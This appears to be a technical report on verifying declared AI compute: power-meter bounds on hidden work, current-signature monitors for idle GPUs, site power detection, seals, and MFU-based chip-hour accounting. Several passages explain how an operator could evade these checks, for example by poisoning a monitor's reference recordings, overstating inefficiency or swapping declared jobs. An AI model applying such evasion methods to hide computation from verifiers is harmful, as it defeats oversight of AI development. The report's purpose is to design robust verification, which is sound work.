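$$s = \frac{e_{\text{high}} - e_{\text{low}}}{e_{\text{extra}}}, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta P_0}{e_{\text{extra}}\,F_{\text{max}}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{F_{\text{max}}^{\text{other}}}{F_{\text{max}}}$$

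The term $s\,h$ comes from the declared work. The verifier knows how many operations that work contained, but the energy of each could lie anywhere between $e_{\text{low}}$ and $e_{\text{high}}$. Dividing the width of that range by $e_{\text{extra}}$, the least energy an additional operation can take, converts the uncertain energy into operations. The term $b$ does the same for $\Delta P_0$, the uncertainty about overhead. $F_{\text{max}}$ is the chip's peak rate in the declared format.

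The second half of the formula sets a limit based on time, without using the meter. Even at peak speed, the declared work would occupy the chip for a share $h$ of the period, leaving $1-h$ for other work. That work may use a faster number format, and $\gamma$ is the ratio of the two formats' peak rates. The smaller of the two limits applies.

For declared 16-bit work on the A100, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. To find $e_{\text{extra}}$, the researchers ran a fixed 16-bit job in ten-second windows and added different amounts of 8-bit arithmetic. Total energy rose almost perfectly linearly, by 0.53 picojoules per added operation. They use the lower confidence limit, 0.51, as $e_{\text{extra}}$. This value is lower than the 0.786 in the earlier table because it excludes baseline power, which a chip that is already on would draw anyway.

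Measured overhead in 25 short windows without any declared work ranged from 62.9 watts, on a cold chip with no program open, to 96.2 watts, immediately after heavy work. From that peak, power fell to 76.5 watts over five consecutive windows. Allowing 5 percent for sensor error widens the range to 59.8–101.0 watts, so $\Delta P_0$ is 41.2 watts. Comparing the typical reading in each state, instead of the extremes, would give a range of 23.9 watts.

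The A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit format and 624 trillion in 8-bit format. Putting all these values into the formulas gives $s \approx 2.14$, $b \approx 0.26$ and $\gamma = 2$.

### Idle claims compared with low-efficiency claims

If an operator declares that an A100 was idle for the whole period, $h$ is zero and $\beta$ is 0.26. The operator could therefore use at most about a quarter of the chip's 16-bit capacity while energy readings still looked consistent with idleness. The worst case is a declared utilization of 42 percent, where the energy limit (2.14 × 0.42 + 0.26) and the time limit (0.58 × 2) are both 1.16. The result can exceed 1 because it compares 8-bit operations with a capacity measured in 16-bit operations.

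The next table compares the limit from time alone with the limit after the verifier adds a power meter. The rows for 11, 20 and 34 percent correspond to xAI's leaked figure, NVIDIA's average for training jobs, and the example cluster that ran 85 percent of the time at 40 percent utilization. The table uses each figure as if it were $h$ on an A100.

| Declared hardware utilization | Limit without a meter | Limit with a meter |
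|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 11% | 1.78 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 34% | 1.32 | 0.99 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Power measurements remove 87 percent of the uncertainty about computation on a chip declared idle. They remove a quarter at 34 percent utilization and none from 42 percent upward, because undeclared work would run out of chip time before it used enough energy to look suspicious. Well-run training jobs often fall close to this worst case, so power is least informative about some of the most ordinary declarations.

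An operator's declaration usually combines idle time with inefficient work, and a power meter would limit hidden computation much more in the idle time. Suppose the example cluster consisted of A100s with a meter on each, and the verifier examined idle and running hours separately. Without meters, the 15 percent of chip-hours declared idle could conceal 8-bit work equal to 30 percent of the cluster's 16-bit capacity. The meters would reduce that to about 4 percent. For the 85 percent of chip-hours spent running at 40 percent utilization, they would reduce the maximum hidden 8-bit work only from 102 percent of the cluster's 16-bit capacity to 95 percent.

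With an idle claim, the verifier also doesn't have to confirm that any declared work took place, which a power meter can't do. The figure of 0.26 assumes the highest reading an idle chip could plausibly produce, so a steady reading near the bottom of the range would leave much less room for hidden work.

The formula probably overstates the worst case, because it combines the least favorable values for energy use and overhead, which may never occur together on one chip. It also uses published peak rates. With the rates that the researchers' own programs reached, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.91. Even so, on a second A100, ten-second runs with the same declared work and nearly the same energy use differed in total computation by up to 41 percent of capacity. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 if the verifier has only a meter and a confirmed number format.

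### Why h is not MFU

A verifier shouldn't use a reported MFU as $h$ in the formula, because chips also use electricity for recalculation, padding and dummy loads, which MFU doesn't count. HFU is closer to $h$, but operators often report it only for the hours when a job was running, while $h$ covers the whole period.

Suppose a job reports an MFU of 40 percent and runs 85 percent of the time. If it repeats no calculations, $h$ is 0.34. If it repeats every forward pass, its HFU is 53 percent and $h$ is 0.45. On an A100, $\beta$ would be 0.99 in the first case and 1.09 in the second. Repeated work raises $h$ relative to MFU and downtime lowers it, so the two errors may partly cancel, but a verifier can't rely on that.

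The peak rate must also match the declared format. For example, using the 16-bit peak instead of the 8-bit peak for DeepSeek-V3 would double $h$.

### What more a verifier would need to know

Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much energy the declared work should have taken. The verifier could rerun that work on its own chips, with the original data, and measure the energy. Kimpson and colleagues assume that this would narrow the range for declared work from 1.09 picojoules per operation to 0.05, which lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.34. They base this assumption on four A100s whose results agreed within 2 to 3 percent. If the verifier's chips differed from the operator's by 0.2 picojoules per operation, as the researchers suggest chips from different makers might, the worst case would be about 0.54.

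Rerunning the operator's work is only effective if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran. A different speed can mean a different voltage, which can change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. If the speed is unknown, rerunning the work brings the worst case down only to about 1. The operator's site could lock its clocks, the chips could report their speed in a form the verifier can authenticate, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it. Kimpson and colleagues consider none of these methods ready for use.

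Their lowest figure, 0.059, also requires two assumptions about what the chips were doing.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The declared number format is correct | 1.16 |
| The declared work's energy is also known, from running it again at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Any other work needs at least as much energy per operation as a real language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and had a program loaded throughout | 0.059 |

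The third row has a large effect because the additional operations that used the least energy in the experiment were multiplications of zeros, which compute nothing useful. For a more realistic figure, the researchers measured one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, on real text. It needed at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. They don't claim that all useful work needs this much energy, and the verifier couldn't measure work it didn't know about. The last row has a smaller effect. A chip that has been working can't have the low overhead of a cold one, which narrows the uncertainty about overhead from 41.2 to 31.3 watts.

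Running the work again can't help check an idle claim, because there is no declared work to repeat. The limit for an idle chip stays at 0.26 unless the verifier makes the same assumption about realistic work, which would reduce it to about 0.05. Knowing which idle state the chip was in would also help. The H100 that Vadari tested drew 50 watts more with a program loaded than without one, so a record of when programs opened and closed could explain much of the variation in idle power.

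The researchers also considered a verifier who could assume that any undeclared work used 16-bit numbers. The worst case is then 0.66, at 34 percent declared utilization. They argue that nobody would train a leading model with the A100's 8-bit format, which handles only whole numbers. That argument is weaker for newer chips that support 8-bit numbers with fractional parts, since DeepSeek trained V3 largely with such numbers.

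### From one chip to a data center

These values come from one chip model in one cluster and may not apply to newer hardware. On NVIDIA's Rubin, $\gamma$ could be nearly 9 instead of 2 because its 4-bit format is much faster. The time limit would then be much looser, and $s$ and $b$ would also need new measurements. The range of voltages is also untested. The A100's own controls kept its clock within about 3 percent of a constant speed during the main experiment, so energy use might vary more than the researchers observed if an operator could set the clock.

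They also took their readings from a sensor inside the chip, which suits a laboratory but not an inspection. An external meter would have its own errors and would also record power lost in conversion and used for cooling, both of which would increase the uncertainty about overhead. The formula uses total energy over a period, so it leaves out the rises and falls in power that might help a verifier identify the kind of work.

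Kimpson and colleagues don't extend the formula to a whole data center, where many chips share power and cooling and the operator decides how to divide the work among them. The position of the meter would matter a great deal. Epoch AI distinguishes the power that goes to the chips, to complete servers, to all computing equipment and to the whole facility, each including the one before. If the overhead of a 100-megawatt site varied by 5 megawatts between cool and hot days, the difference would be enough to run about 2,600 GB200s at 1.9 kilowatts each. A verifier with only a meter at the grid connection might be unable to tell a warm week from thousands of chips starting work, but meters on individual racks would exclude most of the cooling.

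## Checking that chips declared idle are idle

Total energy can't rule out hidden work on a chip declared idle, but the current in the chip's supply cable varies in patterns that depend on the work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a verifier could use these patterns to check an operator's declaration. Kimpson clamped a coil around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. During this time, the chip trained a small language model, ran inference, ran programs unrelated to AI, or sat idle. Kimpson treated inference and idling as declared activity and training as prohibited.

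### How the monitor recognizes declared work

Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and reduced each to 25 numbers. These describe the shape and rhythm of the current but not its size, so the method's evidence differs from an energy meter's.

A program then learned what declared work looks like from recordings of inference and idleness alone. It repeatedly splits the windows at random until each one is separated from the rest. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate, so the program scores each window by how few splits it needed. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 5 percent of windows from separate recordings of declared work exceeded.

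Although the program had no examples of training to learn from, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of idle windows and 0.6 percent of windows in which the chip was generating text. To avoid reacting to isolated flags, the monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows were flagged. It raised one false alarm in 8.35 hours of idleness.

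One false alarm in eight hours is tolerable for a single chip but not for a cluster. If 1,500 of the example cluster's 10,000 chips were idle at a given time, the same rate would produce about 180 false alarms an hour. Inspectors couldn't investigate them all, but they could look for alarms that coincide. A large hidden training run should set off hundreds of monitors together, while false alarms would probably be scattered unless they had a shared cause, such as a software update.

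### Idleness as a declared workload

The monitor detects departures from declared work, whether or not they are training. When Kimpson gave it only recordings of text generation, its alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time that chips were actually idle, because an idle chip doesn't look like one generating text. An operator who wants credit for idle chips therefore has to declare idleness as a workload, and the verifier has to record it like any other workload.

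A less obvious failure occurred when Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings used to teach the program but kept them in those used to set the threshold. Idle windows then looked unusual, which pushed the threshold above the scores for training as well. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day and raised no false alarms. A verifier could discover this fault by running known training on the chip. The working monitor flagged all windows of known training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17 percent.

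The operator can also corrupt the recordings. If it secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor can end up classifying training as normal, again without any outward sign. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, and also spread them over several sessions. In one check, a monitor using a reference made from about four minutes of text generation flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. Witnessing should be easier for idleness than for inference, because an inspector can have the operator close every program and unplug the network first.

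Idle current was less consistent than the current during text generation. The monitor flagged 9 percent of the windows in one idle recording, compared with 0.1 percent in those from the day before. An idle chip draws so little current that much of the recorded signal may have been distortion from frequencies too high for the instrument to measure. Another instrument could therefore have a different false-alarm rate. An idle chip draws more power with a program loaded than without one, so the verifier should probably record each idle state the operator intends to declare.

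An alarm doesn't show that the operator trained a model. The monitor was also in alarm 99.8 percent of the time that the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI. This matters less when the operator claims the chip is idle, because any work contradicts that claim. But a routine hardware test would contradict it too, so the operator would have to declare such tests in advance.

Kimpson used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters. An operator serving many models would have to let the verifier record each kind of work, and nobody has measured how the effort would grow. For a chip that the operator declares idle all month, the verifier might need to record only idleness, although Kimpson didn't test a monitor trained only on such recordings.

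### One meter for a whole site

Scher and Thiergart expect that mass-producing enough sensors to put one on every AI chip in the world could take many months or a couple of years. A single meter on a site's power supply would be much simpler, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether it could detect a large training run.

The researchers looked for the repeating power pattern of training steps. In each step, which takes about a second, the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Customer requests arrive irregularly, so inference doesn't produce this regular pattern. The timing of a real training run drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the researchers adapted a sonar method that tracks a tone as its pitch changes. It detected training in at least 96 percent of five-minute recordings that included a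 large training run, and wrongly flagged 1 percent of recordings that had inference in its place.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second (2 Hz) and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would mean about three alarms a day at an innocent site, so the researchers combined results over a day, which reduced false alarms to about one day in a thousand.

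All of these readings came from a simulation. Its model of training is based on published measurements, but the researchers devised the model of inference themselves and haven't compared it with a real site. When operators in the two studies tried to disguise training, the chip monitor still flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows, and the site meter caught at least 87 percent of runs within a day.

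Kimpson and colleagues compared training with inference, not with an idle site, where training should be easier to notice because nothing else is running. The A100's power controls produce a rhythm of their own, but only when the chip's load varies, not when it is idle. If an operator declares a whole site idle, any steady rhythm would be a reason to inspect it.

A partly idle site is harder to check. In the main simulations, the training run used 90 percent of the site's computing power, although the method still found every run when that share fell to 20 percent. The 15 percent of chips declared idle in the example cluster would be a smaller share than any the researchers tested. If the other 85 percent were doing declared training, they would produce their own rhythm, and one meter couldn't show which chips a second rhythm came from. Batteries that smooth a site's demand could also weaken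 the signal, so the verifier would want its meter between the batteries and the chips.

### Switching chips off

A verifier can avoid much of this interpretation if the operator switches unused chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, would require operators to do this whenever inspectors couldn't otherwise be confident that the chips weren't doing prohibited work. Inspectors or approved devices would continually check that the chips stayed off.

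A power meter gives much stronger evidence about a chip that is off than about one that is idle. Uncertainty about an idle A100's normal power draw could have hidden work equal to about a quarter of the chip's capacity. A chip that is off should draw nothing, so a reading of zero rules out any computation if the chip has no other source of power.

Cutting the power to a whole site would also stop any ordinary computing there, so Scher and Thiergart stress that AI chips should be kept apart from other computers. They also suggest unplugging individual servers and using cameras or visits to confirm it. The draft treaty asks countries to separate the two kinds of computer where possible, though its stated aim is to make monitoring easier.

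Many idle periods last only seconds, which is too short for either method. An operator would have to consolidate work so that whole servers stay empty for days, which might slow responses to customers.

### Spares that must start quickly

Operators also need some unused chips to be ready immediately. Meta's Llama 3 run had about six interruptions a day from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. If the job had waited an extra ten minutes each time for a switched-off spare to start, its 16,384 chips would each have lost about an hour a day, or 16,500 chip-hours in total. At ByteDance's ratio for large jobs, the reserve would be about 66 chips, which could supply 1,600 chip-hours a day. By keeping the spares off, the operator would lose about ten times as much chip time as the spares could supply to a hidden job.

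The risk from leaving spare chips on is small. Sixty-six H100s at 40 percent utilization would take about 15 months to perform 10^24 operations. A verifier could reasonably let an operator keep such a reserve switched on, with a current sensor on each chip and a limit on the number of spares.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya describes another check that might suit these chips. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for pieces of it without warning. If the machine returns them quickly enough, the data must still be there, which leaves no room for a model. Filling the chips' memory would take tens of minutes for a group of servers, and filling their drives would take hours. The operator could overwrite the data as soon as it needed the spare. But the verifier has to be sure the answers come from that machine and not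 a neighboring one, and to Cankaya's knowledge nobody has yet shown that timing over a network can distinguish the two.

### Reserves for busy hours

A company that serves customers may leave many more chips unused. If a service needs all 10,000 of its chips for six hours a day and half of them for the rest of the day, 5,000 chips, or 625 servers, are free for 18 hours. An operator could switch those servers off every evening, but inspectors who relied on seals would have to break and replace 625 seals a day.

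Slower network links may be a better solution. Large training runs need fast connections among thousands of chips. According to Scher and Thiergart, a few dozen to a few hundred well-connected chips can run inference efficiently, and little more than text has to pass between such groups. The operator could keep fast links inside each group and only slow ones between groups. The chips could then serve customers as soon as demand rose, but they would be poorly suited to a large training run.

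Slow links limit what an operator could do with chips falsely declared idle, but they don't prove that the chips are idle. The limit depends on how many chips are in the group. At 40 percent utilization, a single server with eight H100s and no network connection would take ten years to perform 10^24 operations. A group of 256 H100s would take less than four months, so under the draft treaty's ban the verifier would have to insist on smaller groups or check the larger ones in other ways.

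The main drawback for the operator is reduced flexibility, because it would have to change the cabling in view of the verifier's cameras before using the groups together for permitted training. Scher and Thiergart also warn that the method may stop working if developers learn to train large models over slow connections.

### Seals, cameras and storage

If an operator won't need some chips for weeks, inspectors can seal the server cabinet or the disconnected power cable. The seal should show if someone has opened the cabinet or reconnected the cable, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has more than 23,000 seals in place and over 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to figures quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

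Data centers already have security cameras, although Scher and Thiergart think international inspectors would more likely install their own. Their cameras should point at the chips to show whether anyone adds, removes or rewires them. Cankaya considers seals and cameras helpful but doesn't expect tamper-evident devices alone to withstand a highly capable state. Cankaya therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or guards would also monitor the verification equipment.

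A seal costs little, but the operator can't repair or update a sealed server without an inspector. Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept a complete verification system, including equipment that records network traffic, if it cost less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. For 10,000 H100s at the draft treaty's price of about $31,000 each, those limits would be about $31 million and $3 million.

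The operator could also move surplus chips to monitored storage. This gives the longest warning, because the operator would have to move the chips to a data center and install them in servers before using them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors check that a storage building isn't secretly a data center. It also proposes a minimum time that chips must stay in one place, so that an operator can't always claim that the chips an inspector asks to see have just been moved. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction.

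Under the draft treaty, an operator would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving chips. Surplus and broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, so an operator couldn't remove chips from its declaration by calling them defective.

Storage suits chips that the operator has no immediate use for. If customers suddenly wanted 1,500 stored chips, the 14 days' notice alone would cost the operator $1.3 million to $1.6 million in lost rent, at the rates Mirae's analysts estimated for Colossus 1. The notice period would be less of a problem for repairs. Llama 3's training had about four faults a day in chips or their memory. Even if every fault had required a new chip from another site, 57 replacements on hand would have covered the 14 days.

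### Reports from the chip itself

Future chips might not need seals or extra meters to show that they were idle. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, smaller processor. This processor would monitor all data entering or leaving the chip and sign records of the chip's work, which others could check without learning the details. The authors say it could also verify that a chip had been idle or offline. The operator could put the chip back to work at any time, and the records would show it.

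The same processor could require a license that expires. A chip without a current license wouldn't run, which is more reliable than sending it a signal to stop, because the owner could block the signal. If a government could prove that it had issued no license for a chip, and no one else could issue one, other states would know that the chip was off without inspecting it. Petrie and colleagues note that proving that a license was never issued is harder than proving that one was. Licenses would also make operators dependent on whoever issues them, since a refusal to renew would shut down honest work.

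None of this is available on the chips operators have now. The draft treaty's commentary cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist a state cheating in secret. Even then, Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections. Cankaya argues that researchers should stop trying to build complex processors that two rival states could both trust, because there is no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no hidden weakness. Cankaya would instead have each side check results on its own hardware and use simple parts that both can inspect, such as glass fiber splitters, to control what information passes between them.

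## Accounting for chip-hours in the RAND proposal

After confirming which chips were idle, a verifier must still check whether the declared work accounts for the busy chips' time. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues, three of whom work at the American research organization RAND, described three methods for doing this. In each, the verifier independently establishes a total and then works out how much of it the declared work accounts for.

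| Method | Total to be explained | What the declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficiency | Chip-hours in which chips were active | The chip-hours an efficient operator would have needed |
| Measure operations | Operations estimated from power and other readings | Declared operations, plus an allowance for repeated ones |
| Match patterns | Chip-hours in which chips were active | Chip-hours whose readings fit a declared job |

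None of these methods works unless the verifier also checks that the declared jobs really ran and how many operations they required.

### Assuming efficiency

The simplest method assumes that the operator ran its declared work efficiently:

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{assumed MFU}}$$

An idle claim, if the verifier accepts it, reduces the number of chip-hours left to account for. A low-efficiency claim lowers the MFU in the formula, so the same declared work accounts for more chip-hours.

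The verifier could count active chip-hours with an electricity meter on the supply to each server, protected by cameras and tamper-evident packaging. The verifier might not trust the manufacturer's figure for the chip's peak rate, because the manufacturer could be colluding with an operator from the same country. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip with a known one, or taking it apart and scanning its layers. They expect neither task to need much new research, but they list estimating the best achievable MFU among the main unsolved problems.

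### Measuring operations or matching patterns

If the verifier counted operations instead of chip-hours, it would not have to assume an MFU. Slow chips perform fewer operations and idle chips perform none, so an honest operator would have less to explain. But the verifier would have to estimate the operations largely from power draw. In A100 tests by Kimpson and colleagues, such estimates could miss hidden work of up to 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the declared number format.

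A verifier might only be able to list the jobs that fit each server's readings and let the operator show results from one of them. Baker and colleagues describe how an operator could exploit this. Suppose one server's readings fit either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another's fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator runs 200 operations of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second, but declares 100 of A and 100 of B. It has then performed 400 operations and needs to explain only 200. The verifier could reject this declaration because an honest operator would have noticed that swapping the two declared jobs would double the output of both.

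The verifier would also have to decide how many repeated operations to allow, by setting a maximum ratio of HFU to MFU. A maximum of one would allow none. That suits inference, which doesn't normally repeat operations, but it would make training substantially less efficient.

Matching patterns is the method that most favors an inefficient operator. If badly written software keeps chips waiting, the verifier can learn the resulting pattern and count every matching hour as explained. The verifier could learn the pattern by running the declared job on its own chips, or the operator could predict it from a model of the job. However, an operator might find a way to run the job in fewer chip-hours without changing its pattern.

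It could also corrupt the monitor's reference recordings by including a small amount of training in them. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting a full-speed hidden run. Testing the monitor with known training did not reveal the problem, because the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of that training.

### An honest operator with a large gap

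Suppose an operator has 10,000 H100s for 90 days, which gives it 21.6 million available chip-hours. It declares 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP of training in 16-bit format. Its true MFU was 35 percent, so the work took 18.5 million chip-hours, and the chips were idle for the other 3.1 million. The operator is telling the truth about all of this, but the verifier can't be sure and assumes an MFU of 50 percent. An H100 can perform 3.56 × 10^18 operations an hour at peak, so the declared work explains

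$$\frac{2.3 \times 10^{25}}{3.56 \times 10^{18} \times 0.50} \approx 12.9 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

The next table shows what remains and how much computation a hidden job could perform in that time at 50 percent MFU. The figures are rounded.

| | Million chip-hours | FLOP at 50% MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 21.6 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Explained by declared work | 12.9 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Unexplained at first | 8.7 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
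| Confirmed as idle | 3.1 | 0.56 × 10^25 |
| Still unexplained | 5.5 | 0.99 × 10^25 |

These are large amounts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025) discusses the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Confirming the idle time reduces the remainder from well above that threshold to just below it. This gives the verifier little assurance, since a hidden job with an MFU of 51 percent instead of 50 would exceed the threshold.

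A dishonest operator could submit the same declaration. If its chips actually reached 50 percent MFU, it could finish the declared work in 12.9 million chip-hours, use the other 5.5 million to train a secret model, and report an MFU of 35 percent. Its meters would show the same active hours as the honest operator's, so the verifier can't tell the two apart by compute accounting alone, whatever MFU it assumes.

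### Choosing the assumed MFU

The assumed MFU determines which of these two operators the verifier misjudges. The table starts from the 18.5 million active chip-hours, after the verifier has confirmed the idle time. The middle column shows how many of those chip-hours the honest operator can't explain. The last column shows how much of the dishonest operator's hidden work the verifier would mistake for declared work.

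| Assumed MFU | Honest operator's unexplained chip-hours (millions) | Hidden chip-hours that look explained (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0 | 5.5 |
| 40% | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 45% | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 5.5 million. Assuming a high MFU makes an inefficient operator look suspicious, but assuming a lower one makes it easier for a dishonest operator to hide a violation. A compromise of 40 or 45 percent has both problems to a lesser degree.

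An operator could exceed even 50 percent utilization, since ByteDance has reported 55 percent on about 12,000 chips. An operator that matched this could declare 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and hide 1.2 million chip-hours, and its account would still balance at an assumed 50 percent. In the hidden chip-hours it could perform another 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the draft treaty's limit.

How accurate the assumption must be depends on the size of the cluster and the limit that the verifier is enforcing. If a hidden job would run at the assumed MFU, then

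$$\text{unexplained FLOP} = R \times P \times (\text{assumed MFU} - \text{true MFU})$$

where $R$ is the number of active chip-hours and $P$ the peak operations per hour. In the example, each percentage point of error is worth about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. To keep the remainder below 10^25 FLOP, the verifier has to know the true MFU to within 15 points, which seems achievable. For a limit of 10^24 it would need to be within 1.5 points, and Llama 3's MFU fell by twice that when Meta switched to longer texts. With 100,000 chips used in the same way, even the higher limit would require an estimate within 1.5 points.

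More frequent declarations wouldn't solve this. Declaring every month instead of every 90 days would cut the remainder in each period to a third, but a hidden training run can save its progress and continue the next month.

A proposal for enforcing American export controls has the same weakness in reverse. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, would have cloud providers calculate each customer's computation by multiplying the number of chips, time, peak rate and utilization. A provider that can't measure utilization could use a default figure or infer the computation from power use. If the example's operator had rented its chips for the 18.5 million active hours, a default of 50 percent would credit it with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 43 percent more than it performed, and it might appear to exceed a cap it had respected. A default of 35 percent would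 let a customer with higher utilization exceed the cap unnoticed. Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as moderately effective and think they could start within about a year, so someone may have to choose a default fairly soon.

### Benchmarks from similar clusters

To avoid accusing honest operators, Baker and colleagues would assume the best MFU achievable in practice rather than a large overestimate. A verifier could estimate this from published and private figures for similar jobs on similar clusters, or calculate it from a detailed model of the job. Baker and colleagues expect significant uncertainty to remain with either method.

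Published utilization figures alone are too imprecise. Well-run training jobs usually reach 30 to 50 percent, and in the example that 20-point range corresponds to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Private records from the same kind of chip and model would narrow the range, but companies have little reason to share them with a verifier who is inspecting a competitor.

Benchmarks also go out of date as engineers improve training software. If the operator in the example matched the 1.25-fold improvement in ByteDance's dense job and did not disclose it, its MFU would rise from 35 to 44 percent, and it could do the declared work in 80 percent of the time. That would free 3.7 million chip-hours, enough for a hidden job of nearly 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest combining the assumed MFU with pattern matching, because a change in the software might also change the chips' power draw or network traffic.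 This seems to be the best use of a benchmark, provided the verifier recorded the job's pattern before the improvement.

### Running samples of the work again

A verifier could also check a declaration by repeating parts of the declared training. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages. The verifier would pick two neighboring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them on a secure cluster, and see whether the result nearly matched the later checkpoint. If the operator had invented 30 percent of the declared steps, ten random samples would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one invented step. Repeating 1 percent of the example's work at the operator's efficiency would take about 185,000 chip-hours, or just under eight days on 1,000 chips.

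An operator can exaggerate its work without inventing results, however. Baker and colleagues describe three ways:

- It could claim to have run the same job more often than it did. The verifier would look for duplicates and limit how many it accepts.
- It could submit code containing useless calculations that it never carried out. The verifier could search the code for them, but the researchers consider this the hardest trick to counter.
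- It could declare that a large model answered requests when a cheaper method had predicted the answers. The verifier could ask for the model's intermediate results, which would be harder to predict.

Repeating samples is much less useful against a false claim of low efficiency, because the operator really did the declared work and misreported only its speed. The repeated steps would match the checkpoints whether the original run took 18.5 million or 12.9 million chip-hours. The verifier could also time the operator's code, and the RAND proposal mentions that operators may have to submit a version that runs at the claimed original speed. But a dishonest operator could submit slow code and keep the fast version for itself. A test on a small cluster may also run more efficiently than the original job did.

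The verifier's own engineers could instead try to speed up the submitted code. If they doubled its speed in a week, the operator would have to explain why its staff hadn't. Such a speedup would be a reason for suspicion but not proof, as the forgotten debugging setting at NVIDIA shows.

Compute accounting also relies on repeated samples to confirm the declared operations, and those samples are more convincing if the operator had no spare computation that it could use to forge a training record. Baker and colleagues list compute accounting as one of the safeguards against such forgeries. In the example, 5.5 million chip-hours are unexplained, so this safeguard would be weak.

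### Helping the operator become efficient

Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help an honest operator that can't reach the assumed MFU, and that the operator might pay for this help out of its savings. In the example, raising the MFU from 35 to 50 percent would close the gap, because the declared work would then need only 12.9 million chip-hours and the verifier could confirm that the rest were idle.

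The operator could also do 43 percent more work with the same chips, as if it had bought about 4,300 more H100s. If the verifier represents a rival state, that state would be strengthening the AI program it wanted to limit. Baker and his coauthors acknowledge that this is technology transfer, but argue that payment would make it more acceptable and that the possible gains are limited, since many training jobs already reach about 50 percent utilization. But the gains are smallest for operators that are already efficient and don't need the help.

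Such help can be politically sensitive. In January 2026, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) wrote to the US commerce secretary about NVIDIA's work with DeepSeek. Citing NVIDIA's records, he wrote that its staff had helped DeepSeek achieve major gains in training efficiency, and that this undermined the limits export controls were meant to impose. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reported the accusation the next day.

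The letter doesn't show how much of DeepSeek's efficiency came from NVIDIA's support. DeepSeek had already published the chip-hour total that the letter quotes for V3, and the chairman was arguing for stricter enforcement of export rules. But he acknowledged that DeepSeek had looked like an ordinary civilian company at the time and was on no American blacklist. If a supplier's support for a lawful customer can cause this much trouble, a government would find it very hard to send engineers to tune a rival's cluster.

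Some operators also accept low utilization so they can answer customers quickly. Technical help wouldn't change that choice, but the verifier could check the explanation by sending requests as a customer and timing the answers.

### When the gap remains

After these checks, the verifier may still have several million unexplained chip-hours and no evidence of a hidden job. Baker and colleagues describe increasingly severe responses, starting with the verifier asking for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. The operator in the example could respond with performance traces and a history of changes to its code.

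If that didn't settle the matter, the verifier could investigate this cluster more closely than it could investigate every cluster. It might repeat more of the declared work, interview more staff or add sensors. The extra inspections would burden the operator too, which gives it a reason to keep good records.

The next step would be to relax the operator's confidentiality. Automated tests that normally report only whether the operator complied could report more detail, and eventually inspectors might read the code themselves. This would probably resolve many low-efficiency claims, because an experienced engineer with the code and traces can often see why a job is slow. It would also expose the operator's most valuable secrets, so an honest company might prefer to remain under suspicion.

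In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips. At the rents estimated for Colossus 1, shutting down 10,000 chips would cost about $620,000 to $740,000 a day. A shutdown would prevent further hidden work but provide little evidence about the previous 90 days.

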